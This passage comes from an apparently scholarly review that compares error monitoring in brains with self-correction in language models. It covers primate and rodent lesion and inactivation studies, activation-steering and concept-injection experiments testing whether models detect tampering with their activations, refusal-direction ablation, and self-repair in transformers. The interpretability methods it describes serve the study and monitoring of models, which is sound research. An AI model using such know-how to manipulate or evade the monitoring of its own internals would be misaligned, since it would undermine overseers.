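Other experiments also support a role for the prefrontal cortex in judging memory. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that permanent damage to the upper lateral prefrontal cortex impaired monkeys' judgements of their own memory, whereas damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, did not. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* describes an experiment in which silencing the very front of the prefrontal cortex impaired monkeys' awareness that something was new to them, but not their judgements about things they had experienced. Different regions seem to support judgements about different kinds of memory, so a search for one general monitor could miss them.

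Betting on a memory is closer to error monitoring than learning from tokens is, because the monkey must judge its answer without being told whether it was right. But it may bet based on how familiar the picture felt, without comparing that feeling with its answer. The bet also comes several seconds after the answer, so these results don't show which region produces the fast signal that follows a slip.

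Monkeys may also find another way to judge their answers when a brain region is disrupted. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports that monkeys' confidence normally did not depend on how quickly they had responded. When the researchers disrupted part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, the monkeys began to rely on their response times, and their confidence judgements remained better than chance. Some of this remaining accuracy may have come from the substitute cue, so it doesn't show how much the disrupted region normally contributes.

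## Steering a language model off course and watching for correction

If a language model corrects itself after researchers disturb its internal activity, it may have detected the disturbance, or it may only have responded to something unusual in the text it had already written. Monkeys with a disrupted prefrontal cortex could similarly judge their answers from an indirect cue, their response times. Steering experiments can separate the two explanations for the model's correction because researchers can change its activity and its text independently.

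### Restarts under steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet or calculate a probability. They steered each answer towards an unrelated topic. To do this, they chose a latent of a sparse autoencoder that the question did not normally activate, and added its direction $v$ to the residual stream at every token:

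$$h' = h + b\,v,$$

where $b$ sets the strength. In one case, the question was about probability and the latent was about body positions. Llama-3.3-70B started to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics. The steering stayed on throughout. McKenzie and colleagues call such recovery *endogenous steering resistance*.

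A second language model split each response into attempts wherever the text explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered responses. In about half of those, or 3.8 per cent of all responses, the last attempt scored higher than the first. The four smaller models recovered in less than 1 per cent of responses. They may also have drifted back to the question without saying so, which this method does not count. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with directions derived from Wikipedia article titles gave a similar recovery rate (3.6 per cent), so the effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

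Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 responses. But their unsteered answers scored about 91 on average, so they had almost nothing to correct. This result shows that needless restarts are very rare, not that the models detect steering. A baseline this low would be hard to get with reasoning models, which often correct themselves in ordinary use.

### Why recovery peaks at intermediate strength

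The same steering strength can disrupt a model severely along one direction and barely affect it along another. McKenzie and colleagues therefore set the strength separately for each latent, at the level where first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100. In the stop-signal task, experimenters similarly adjust the delay before the signal until the participant fails to stop about half the time.

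They also tried ten strengths around this threshold, with about 226 responses at each. Restarts were most common just below the threshold, at 2.7 per cent. (This is lower than 7.4 per cent because they did not adjust the strength to each latent here.) The peak makes sense if we split recovery into three steps:

$$P(\text{recovery}) = P(\text{off topic})\,P(\text{restart}\mid\text{off topic})\,P(\text{success}\mid\text{restart}).$$

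Stronger steering raises the first factor but eventually lowers the other two as the output becomes repetitive. With invented numbers, weak steering might give 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 1.8 per cent, moderate steering 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.6, or 4.3 per cent, and strong steering 1 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent. A peak at moderate steering therefore doesn't require a monitor that responds best to moderate disturbances. The peak's position is also uncertain, because 2.7 per cent of 226 responses is only about six.

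### The same text without the steering

To test whether off-topic text alone causes restarts, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses and *prefilled* them, placing them at the start of a new answer as if the model had just written them. Llama-3.3-70B then continued without steering. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of responses, depending on the prefill's length, and about 95 per cent of these restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, the model restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of responses to the same questions, and about half of those restarts helped. The main experiment's 7.4 per cent is not the right comparison because it includes questions where the model corrected itself early, which this test excluded by requiring long off-topic passages.

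Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, even if the model doesn't detect the steering. If anything, steering seems to hinder correction. One plausible reason is that steering towards body positions also makes text about them seem more appropriate. In that case, the steering would have disrupted the model's error monitoring as well as its text generation.

The comparison is imperfect because the steered model wrote its own text, while the unsteered model received selected passages. A cleaner test would give the model the same passages with steering on and off. The result also doesn't rule out an internal signal that adds to the effect of the text.

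Staying on topic after a restart is harder to explain. For 447 recovery episodes, McKenzie and colleagues used a separate relevance score to compare the model's text after the restart with two other steered continuations.

| Text under steering | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no text supplied | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

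The on-topic passage raised the score by about 22 points and the model's own restart raised it by about 46, so ordinary continuation of on-topic text accounts for about half of the recovery. The rest may come from the model actively resisting the steering, or only from the correction being better context because it mentions the mistake.

Selection could also explain some of it. The researchers used episodes in which the last attempt had improved on the first, which favours high scores in the last row, but they did not select the other continuations for success. They could remove this bias by cutting each response just after the restart phrase, generating several new continuations under steering, and scoring all of them.

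### Removing 26 latents

To find latents involved in correction, McKenzie and colleagues paired unsteered answers with the wrong questions and looked for latents whose activity differed between these pairs and the correct ones. They found 26 and set them to zero while steering the model. As a control, they did the same with three random sets of 26 latents whose normal activity was similar to that of the original 26.

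| | No ablation | 26 selected latents | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a restart | 7.4% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Responses that improved after one | 3.8% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Average first-attempt score | 26.3 | 27.4 | 27.1 |

If we treat the responses as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop in restarts is about 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. First attempts did not get worse, so the ablation did not simply damage the performer. Still, three-quarters of the restarts remained. Removing more latents might prevent more of them, but the effect may not grow in proportion to the number removed.

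McKenzie and colleagues first called these latents "off-topic detectors", then renamed them "self-correction-associated latents" after reviewers commented. The descriptions of what each latent responds to came from an automatic method that is often wrong. Only 14 of the 26 were significantly more active on off-topic text, and eight were on average more active on text that stayed on topic. In a test with 20 new questions, ablating only those eight reduced recovery about as much as ablating the other 18, which would be odd if the set worked by detecting off-topic text. However, the test produced very few recoveries, with 12 in 239 responses without ablation and between 7 and 9 with each ablation.

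The latents may instead help to produce the words of a restart, since some of their descriptions mention hesitation or dismay. They were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part of responses that later recovered as in responses that were on topic from the start. This timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because the latents could be reacting to any off-topic text. A comparison with off-topic responses that never recovered would be more useful.

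Instructing a language model to stop and get back on track when it went off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent, but still only about half of the restarts helped. Training Llama-3.1-8B on written examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without making them more successful. Both changes may have lowered the threshold for restarting without improving detection of off-topic text. Counting needless restarts in unsteered answers would help test this, whereas the number of restarts alone could wrongly suggest better monitoring.

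### Asking a model about injected concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes asking models directly whether they detected a disturbance. To obtain a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activity on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity on the same request about other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activity, starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the answer.

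An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed detection before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials with the best layer and strength. None of the released Claude models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, which is still far below the 20 per cent success rate. Choosing the best of many settings probably inflated the success rate somewhat.

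The rule about order excludes responses in which the model learns of the injection by reading its own answer. In one response, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and only then reported an injection. Strength also mattered, since the model usually missed weak injections, and strong ones made it talk about the concept without reporting anything unusual.

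An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found a large bias towards "yes" in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The model seemed to detect strong injections in the first layer with 97 per cent accuracy, but the same injections pushed it just as strongly towards "yes" when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost identical across 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the "yes" answers were no evidence of detection.

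Hahami and colleagues then asked questions that the model couldn't answer correctly just by favouring "yes". It identified which of ten sentences had an injection with up to 88 per cent accuracy (chance is 10 per cent), and which of two injections was stronger with up to 83 per cent accuracy (chance is 50 per cent). It could do both only when the injections were in early layers. Activity there still closely reflects the words, so the injection may have acted much like a change in wording, and the model may have just picked the strangest sentence.

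In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54 per cent of usable responses and Llama in up to 32 per cent. Neither reported one in the few dozen trials without injections. But at one of the better settings, Qwen answered "yes" 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than this at the same setting, so a bias towards answering "yes" explains only part of the result.

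The models were poor at naming the injected concept. Three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". When the researchers stopped steering Qwen before its answer began, it claimed to detect an injection almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it. An error monitor could work the same way, since it can be useful without identifying the right answer.

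### Changing the activity but not the text

The most direct way to tell whether a model detects steering internally, rather than by reading its effects in the text, is to keep every word the same. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a fixed opening exchange. They then removed the steering and asked, in a second fixed exchange, whether anyone had injected a concept. A transformer stores part of its activity at each position, and later positions can attend to it, so the injection could still affect the answer. Because the text was identical with and without the injection, any difference in the answer had to come from this stored activity.

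When the prompt only asked whether there had been an injection, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt also explained how a model might detect an injection, the probability rose from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. The injection hardly changed answers to simple factual questions, but it shifted answers to questions with common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. This was sometimes more than it shifted answers about the injection, so some of the apparent detection may be general uncertainty. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanation instead lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

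Researchers could test whether a model's stored activity contributes to restarts by steering the model while it processes an on-topic passage, then removing the steering and letting it continue. If the model restarted more often than after the same passage without steering, the stored activity must have contributed. This is the reverse of McKenzie and colleagues' prefill test, which changed the text and left the activity undisturbed.

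In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the components of Gemma3-27B that detect injections. They found latents, which they call *gates*, that promote the answer "No" and are most active without an injection. Many latents in earlier layers respond to injections in particular directions, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the most important gates to their uninjected level, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Removing small groups of the earlier latents had much less effect, which suggests that the evidence of an injection is spread across many of them. The gate pattern was much weaker before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

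The measured detection rate also depends on how willing a model is to report what it detects. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its hit rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false-alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The sensitivity score $d$, calculated from these two rates, has no finite value when there are no false alarms. But if the true false-alarm rate before the change was 0.1 per cent, $d$ was 1.85 before and 1.81 after. The change may therefore have made the model more willing to report injections without making it better at detecting them. This fits the researchers' view that the model normally under-reports what it can detect.

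### A planted word and a false intention

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to error monitoring than these injections, which are not errors by the model. Claude read a sentence and was asked which word came to mind, but Lindsey prefilled its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said the word was an accident. In the typing experiment, by contrast, people blamed themselves for errors that the experimenters had inserted.

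Lindsey then injected the concept of bread while the model processed the part of the sentence before the planted word. This made Claude Opus 4.1 accept the planted word as intentional more often. Neither injecting an unrelated concept nor injecting bread after the planted word had this effect. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection had not simply overwritten the words in it.

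A standard transformer has no separate efference copy, but its stored activity includes expectations about what comes next. The experiment suggests that Claude uses this activity to judge whether a word was its own, much as the brain compares an actual response with an expected one in the oldest account of the error-related negativity. However, injecting the concept of bread may also have made the sentence seem more related to bread, which would have changed a fresh judgement of whether the word fitted. Claude copied the sentence correctly, which shows that its words survived the injection, but their associations could still have changed.

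### Correct reports that bypass the internal state

A model can report its internal state correctly without basing the report on that state. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this *causal bypassing* in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. For example, injecting the concept of bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model might name the right concept without recognizing its internal state. They consider detecting the injection stronger evidence of introspection, because the concept of bread is unrelated to being injected.

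One reader objected that a tendency to mention bread might itself lead the model to answer "yes", because that answer lets it use the word. Lindsey tested this by telling Claude to name any concept if it detected nothing. Claude still detected 18 per cent of injections, which makes this explanation less likely.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, studied bypass in a setting where the correct report is known exactly. In their main experiments, they trained small models to report how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. If the neuron tends to fire on French words, a model can do well by recognising French without reading the neuron. The researchers therefore tested each model on ordinary text, then replaced the neuron's value while leaving the text unchanged and checked whether the report changed to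 match.

| Reports on ordinary text | Reports on replaced values | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The model bypasses the neuron |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The model detects the replacement but doesn't read natural values |
| Accurate | Accurate | The model reads the neuron |

Training on ordinary text mostly produced the pattern in the first row, especially for neurons in late layers and for words far from the question. In *interventional training*, Tang and colleagues also replaced the neuron's value during training and penalised reports that did not match the new value:

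$$L = w\,L_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{replaced}} + \beta\,L_{\text{drift}}.$$

The last term discourages changes to the model's ordinary predictions. After this training, reports followed the replaced values much better and remained accurate on ordinary text. They also became more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. But the ability did not extend to neurons or layers outside the training. So teaching a model to report some known neurons would not make its reports about an undiscovered error signal trustworthy.

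A model might also pass the two tests in different ways, predicting natural values from the text and reading the neuron only when its value is unusual. The attention heads that carried natural and replaced values overlapped substantially, but not completely, and some attended to the neuron's position mainly when the replaced value was large. The test values came from a natural range, which makes this explanation less of a concern.

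Error reports can also bypass the error signal. A model may report being unsure of an obscure person's birth date because the person is obscure, rather than because of any sign that its answer is wrong. To test this, researchers could keep the question and answer the same, change the suspected error signal, and see whether the report changes. If the report stays the same, it may bypass the signal, or later layers may have undone the change.

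### Steering compared with microstimulation

Steering can show that activity influences behaviour, but not that the system normally uses it that way. The same is true of Stuphorn and Schall's electrical stimulation of the supplementary eye field. Both methods can also push activity outside its natural range. McKenzie and colleagues added the same vector at every token, at a strength they chose for its effect on the answer, not to match the latent's natural activity. For Llama-3.3-70B, they took the vectors from an autoencoder trained on layer 50 and added them at layer 33, where they may have a different meaning. Lindsey found that Claude detected the reverse of a concept vector about as well as the original, although the reverse has no obvious meaning. This suggests that the model was partly reacting to abnormal activity in general.

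With a language model, however, researchers can measure how unnatural their intervention is. They can record $h\cdot v$, the activity along the steering direction, on a large amount of ordinary text and keep the steered values within the range they observe. Random vectors of the same length can serve as a control, like stimulation at another site in a brain study. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, such vectors barely changed the answers.

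McKenzie and colleagues used steering to cause errors, whereas Stuphorn and Schall stimulated a region that already seemed to register them. A closer match to the stimulation study would be to raise the activity of the 26 latents while a model writes a correct answer. If the model then restarted needlessly, this would suggest that the latents can drive correction, though they might do so by producing the words of a restart rather than by signalling an error.

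## How behaviour recovers when a brain region is disrupted

Ullsperger and von Cramon's basal ganglia patients corrected their errors normally despite a greatly reduced error-related negativity (ERN). Either corrections never required that signal, or other regions had taken over since the damage. Because such compensation is possible, unchanged behaviour after a disruption doesn't show that the disrupted region normally plays no part. A sudden disturbance can also impair other regions that would work well without the disrupted one once they had adjusted, so a change in behaviour isn't proof that the region is essential.

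Most experiments that distinguish these possibilities concern movement or perception, not error monitoring. Their designs also suit error monitoring, but their findings about the speed of recovery may not apply. A backup that takes several hundred milliseconds to act can still help with a slow decision, but it would be too late for the average correction of a slip, which is under way about 110 milliseconds after the wrong key press.

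### Disrupting a second region

O'Shea, Johansen-Berg and colleagues (2007), in *Functionally-specific reorganisation in human dorsal premotor cortex*, gave 11 people one magnetic pulse a second for 15 minutes over the left dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to choose between movements. The pulses did not change performance on a task in which participants had to choose a response, or on one in which they always made the same response. But the motor cortex had become less excitable, so the unchanged performance cannot be explained by the stimulation failing to affect the brain.

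Brain scans showed that after the pulses, activity rose in the right premotor cortex and in connected regions near the midline, but only when people had to choose. Pulses over the left sensorimotor cortex did not have this effect.

The extra activity on the right could have been helping, or it could have been a side effect of disturbing the left. To find out, the researchers applied transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) to the right premotor cortex as well. This time performance got worse, so the right side had been helping to keep behaviour normal.

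This inference requires that right-sided pulses do less harm when the left side is intact. If $H$ is the harm from each disruption, the quantity of interest is

$$I = H_{\text{both}} - (H_{\text{left}} + H_{\text{right}}).$$

Suppose left-sided pulses don't slow responses, right-sided pulses slow them by 5 milliseconds, and both together slow them by 40. Then $I$ is 35 milliseconds, an effect that disrupting either side alone would not have revealed. If both together slowed responses by only 5 milliseconds, there would be no sign that one side had been compensating for the other.

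Johansen-Berg, Rushworth and colleagues made a similar comparison in *The role of ipsilateral premotor cortex in hand movement after stroke*, where the first disruption was a stroke. They applied TMS to motor areas on the same side as the moving hand. The stimulation affected patients more than healthy people, although the size of the difference depended on where and when the pulses arrived.

### A second copy is not always a backup

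A backup can also work before the brain has had time to reorganise. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to silence the premotor cortex of mice that were planning a movement. The activity that specified the coming movement quickly returned when they silenced one side, but not when they silenced both. Each side could also maintain a plan after the researchers cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. Each hemisphere therefore seems to hold its own copy of the plan, which can be used to restore the other's.

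A follow-up, *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021), found that this recovery doesn't happen in every mouse. Mice felt a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and licked left or right depending on where the pole had been. Briefly silencing one side during the wait lowered accuracy only from 83.9 to 77.3 per cent on average. In some mice, each hemisphere kept its plan while the other was silent, but in others, silencing the left side also abolished the plan on the right, and the plan did not recover.

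Yet the researchers could usually predict the lick from recordings of either hemisphere. In the mice that did not recover, the right side had a copy of the plan only while the left side supplied it. So finding the same signal in two places is poor evidence that one can back up the other. Error signals appear in both the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA) and the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), but if the ACC merely receives its signal from the pre-SMA, it cannot take over when the pre-SMA fails.

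The backup for a disrupted brain region may be a different region rather than its counterpart in the other hemisphere. *Methods matter*, a primer on disruption techniques, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can both trigger saccades. An animal that permanently loses either one has only temporary difficulty making saccades, but the difficulty lasts if it loses both. An experimenter who tests only mirror-image sites could therefore miss a backup.

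### Skills that survive a lesion but not a brief inactivation

Briefly disrupting a brain region can give a less accurate picture of what it does than destroying it, even though brief disruption leaves less time for compensation. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) describe an example in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water, and each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. Silencing the motor cortex with muscimol severely disrupted this skill in five rats. But rats with a destroyed motor cortex could still perform it when tested 5 to 10 days after the damage, without any practice in between.

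Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that an injection accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex, so Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, decided to destroy that part of the cortex completely. Ten days later, the rat pressed the lever correctly. Muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, had done more harm than the lesion even though it affected a much smaller volume, so the amount of silenced tissue cannot explain the difference.

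A backup that takes days to come into use could explain these results, but one that was ready from the start could not, because it should have protected the rats during the brief inactivation too. To look for another explanation, Otchy and colleagues turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are better known. A region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which controls the timing of the song. Birds sang normally two days after the researchers had destroyed Nif on both sides. But when the researchers silenced Nif with the drug muscimol, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, and their songs had lost their structure, much like those of birds without an HVC. Injections slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

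The researchers then destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. HVC activity immediately fell sharply, and the first songs were often degraded. Over the next few days, both the song and the pattern of HVC activity returned to normal. The more of Nif a lesion had destroyed, the more HVC activity initially changed, which makes it less likely that the change was a general effect of the procedure. Only 4 of the 11 lesions were large enough for the main analysis.

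The *off-target account* is that HVC stores the song but needs a certain amount of input to work. In a simplified version of the researchers' computer model, a neuron fires if

$$x_{\text{HVC}} + x_{\text{Nif}} \geq \theta,$$

where the two $x$ values are its inputs from each region and $\theta$ is its threshold. With invented inputs of 8 and 4 and a threshold of 10, the neuron fires. Without Nif, the total is only 8, so the neuron stays silent and the sequence that times the song can break off. If the neuron responds to its own inactivity by lowering its threshold to 7, it fires again, and the song returns without relearning. The model fits the birds' behaviour, since their songs slowed down and broke off early after the lesions and later recovered, though other mechanisms could produce the same recovery.

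Otchy and colleagues call a region *permissive* if a behaviour depends on its activity at the moment but not on any information it supplies, and *instructive* if it contributes information or computation unavailable elsewhere. Brief disruption alone can't show which kind a region is. In Miyamoto and colleagues' monkeys, for example, muscimol in area 9 made bets about remembered pictures less accurate. Area 9 may have been judging the memories, or only supplying input to a region that judges them. Kwok, Cai and Buckley found that permanent damage also impaired such judgements, which would be surprising if the region were merely permissive and the rest of the network could adjust to its loss.

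### An effect that fades while the neurons stay silent

Compensation can also hide the role of a region that normally contributes to a decision. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) asked two monkeys to judge whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. On half of the trials, the monkeys could take a small guaranteed reward instead of answering, which they did more often when the motion was weak. The researchers had made neurons in area MT, which registers visual motion, sensitive to light. On half of the trials, they used light to suppress a small cluster of neurons that responded most strongly to the same direction of motion.

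The suppression biased the monkeys against that direction, and their confidence shifted as if the motion itself had changed. The table gives the shifts in percentage points of motion strength (the share of dots that move together). It includes only trials on which the light suppressed the neurons by more than a quarter. The last two rows come from the first 500 trials of each session.

| Trials | Shift in choices | Shift in confidence |
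|---|---|---|
| First 500 trials of a session | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Later trials | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Shorter displays | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Longer displays | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The effect faded over tens of minutes even though the light was suppressing the neurons at least as strongly as before. It was also largely absent when the dots moved for more than about 350 milliseconds. This is odd because the monkeys could not know at the start of a trial how long it would last, and the light suppressed early activity equally on short and long trials. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that later stages of processing treat the suppressed signal as unreliable and rely on other neurons. The monkeys earned about 4 per cent more reward on trials with the light, so they had no obvious incentive to learn to ignore its effects.

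Most individual sessions showed no reliable effect when analysed as a whole. An error-monitoring study that averages hundreds of trials after stimulation could miss an early effect in the same way. People can also recover quickly. *Impairment of Auditory-Motor Timing and Compensatory Reorganization after Ventral Premotor Cortex Stimulation* (Kornysheva and Schubotz, 2011) reports that TMS made people tap less accurately in time with a rhythm in the first block of trials after the pulses. Comparing early with late trials is an easy way to check for such an effect, although errors may be too rare to measure the ERN separately in each.

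Area MT supplies the evidence for the decision, and any faults in that evidence will also affect a monitor that uses it. The change in confidence therefore does not show that MT is a monitor.

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) found similar compensation after silencing a much larger area. They inactivated the lateral intraparietal area, which helps to turn visual evidence into eye movements, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys. The monkeys became biased against targets on the opposite side, but in most sessions the bias had nearly disappeared after 500 trials. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also shrank from one session to the next, although the drug still silenced the neurons each time. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that some earlier experiments found little or no effect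 of inactivating this area because they silenced too few of the relevant neurons, which made the effect smaller and compensation faster.

At the end of the experiment, the experimenters offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side. Both still strongly favoured the side that the inactivation had not affected. A general recovery should have removed this bias too, so the monkeys had probably compensated only in the task they had been doing.

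### Four kinds of recovery

We can sort these cases by how quickly compensation starts and whether it needs practice. The times are approximate, and a single recovery can involve several mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Typical time | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy already in place | Less than a second | Disrupt both regions at once, and each alone |
| Rapid rebalancing | Hours to days | Record from connected regions, and withhold practice |
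| Changed strategy | Minutes or longer | Measure how the subject does the task, then remove the new cue or method |
| Relearning | Days to months | Vary practice while keeping the time since the disruption constant |

To detect redundancy, the experimenter must disrupt the second region immediately after the first. After a delay, the same test can also reveal a region that has taken over through rebalancing or learning. *Grey matter volumetric changes related to recovery from hand paresis* describes rodents that regained the ability to grasp after a stroke because a medial premotor region had reorganised. A second stroke in that region brought the deficit back, which shows that the region had become necessary for grasping, but not that it was a backup before the first stroke.

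Rapid rebalancing should restore behaviour even if the animal has had no chance to practise, but it need not restore the original activity. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently muting many of HVC's inhibitory neurons disrupted birds' songs for 30 to 90 days. The songs then recovered, but some HVC activity remained abnormal. Normal behaviour with an abnormal signal, as in Ullsperger and von Cramon's patients, can therefore be a sign of recovery by other means and doesn't prove that the signal was useless before the damage.

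After a brain region is disrupted, an animal can still score normally by using a different strategy. *Combining robotic training and inactivation of the healthy hemisphere* distinguishes mice that regain their old paw movements after a stroke from mice that develop substitute movements. Scoring only whether a mouse succeeds could miss this difference. The clearest example in self-judgement is the monkeys that began to base their confidence on response times when researchers disrupted their lateral prefrontal cortex. If the experimenter selected right and wrong answers with equal response times, that cue would no longer help, and any remaining accuracy in the monkeys' confidence would have to come from something else.

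Relearning is hard to separate from rebalancing because patients and animals usually practise while they recover. *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions* reports that monkeys with damage to the left frontal cortex improved on a memory task after about eight weeks, as connections within the frontal lobes returned largely to normal. They recovered only weakly after a second lesion on the other side. The intact side therefore probably mattered for the first recovery, but the result doesn't show whether it helped through practice or through time alone. Comparing monkeys that did and did not practise during those eight weeks would separate the two.

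### Fewer corrections after TMS, but not after a lesion

In a study by Rollnik and colleagues, participants corrected slightly fewer errors after magnetic pulses over the medial frontal cortex. Modirrousta and Fellows found that patients with permanent damage to the dorsal ACC corrected about as many errors as healthy people did. The brief disruption seems to have done more harm than the lasting one, as in Otchy and colleagues' rats.

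Several of the patients still had one intact side, so redundancy could explain this if the pulses affected both hemispheres, which is likely with a coil over the midline. If so, disrupting the intact side with TMS should reduce a patient's corrections more than the same pulses reduce a healthy person's. Rebalancing could explain it if the pulses disturbed motor regions that later adjust to the loss of the ACC. Rollnik and colleagues saw no sign of such a disturbance, but their study was small. If rebalancing is the explanation, patients should correct fewer errors in the first days after the damage and improve without practising the task. Relearning is also possible, because the patients had made and corrected everyday mistakes for at least six months.

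A changed strategy has the most direct support, because the patients took about three times as long as healthy people to correct an error. This fits a switch to a slower route, although the correct response may only have been delayed. An experiment that allowed only 300 milliseconds for each correction would probably have found a large deficit. The patient and stimulation results may not conflict, since the pulses had a small effect and probably acted more on the pre-SMA than on the ACC.

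## Whether language models compensate for removed components

Brains can take days or months to recover from the loss of a region, but language models can partly compensate for a removed component within a single run, without any change to their weights. Interpretability researchers call this *self-repair* and disagree about its cause. Spare components may start to contribute when others fail, or some components may counteract the removed one all along and do so less once it is gone. Which explanation is right affects what we can conclude when a suspected checking circuit seems to survive ablation.

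### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small chooses the right one of two names to complete a sentence. For example, the right name to follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". The model gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and the researchers measured how far the right name's logit exceeded the other name's. The average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

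Three of the model's 144 attention heads, called *name movers*, perform most of the last step by attending to the name that has appeared only once and raising its logit. Two *negative name movers* attend to the same name but lower its logit.

The researchers then removed all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about unrelated names. The difference between the two logits fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads now directly influenced the answer, and Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential ones *backup name movers*. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, and two had copied both names equally. The researchers guessed that GPT-2 had developed the backups because its training used *dropout*, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

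Removing one head at a time is a poor way to find such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads other than the three name movers by the effect of removing each one, and this ranking separated the eight known backups from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.60. Ranking the heads by how much that effect grew after the name movers were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94. The experiment that applied magnetic pulses to the right premotor cortex after disrupting the left used the same logic.

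### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. After the removal, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. They named this response the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

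Some late MLP layers also changed. In the intact model, they lowered the logit of the model's favoured token, and after the removal they lowered it less. Both changes were largest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 per cent of the loss.

To measure this, the researchers compared two effects of removing a component. The *direct effect* is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original value. The *total effect* is the change when later components are free to respond. We might expect the total effect to be larger, since removing a component also deprives later ones of their input. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. Self-repair is the difference:

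$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

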